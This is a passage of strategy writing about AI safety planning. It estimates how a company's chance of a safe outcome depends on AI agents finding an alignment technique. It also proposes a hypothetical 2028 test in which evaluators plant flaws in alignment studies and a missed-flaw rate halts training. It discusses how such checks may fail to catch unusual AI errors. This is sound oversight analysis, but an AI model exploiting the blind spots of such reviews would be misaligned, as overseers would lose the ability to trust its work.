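If the agents were certain to fail, the chance of a safe outcome would drop to 30%, so half of the plan's chance of success depends on the technique. This calculation also helps the company decide where to put its effort. Improving the fallback from 30% to 50% would raise the total to 68%. To get the same gain from the technique, the company would have to raise the agents' chance of finding it from 60% to 76%.

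In January 2028, outside evaluators hide serious flaws in 100 alignment studies. If the company's agents and reviewers find fewer than 95 of the flaws, the company stops training more capable models. A fail would be strong evidence that the reviewers miss serious flaws, but a pass would be weak evidence that they can catch the stranger mistakes AI systems make, because the evaluators can plant only flaws they can think of.

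If the company stops but its rival doesn't, the fallback works only if governments can restrain the rival in January 2028. Governments can't pass a law or negotiate an agreement in a few weeks, so the company has to start pressing for one now, while it still expects its agents to succeed.
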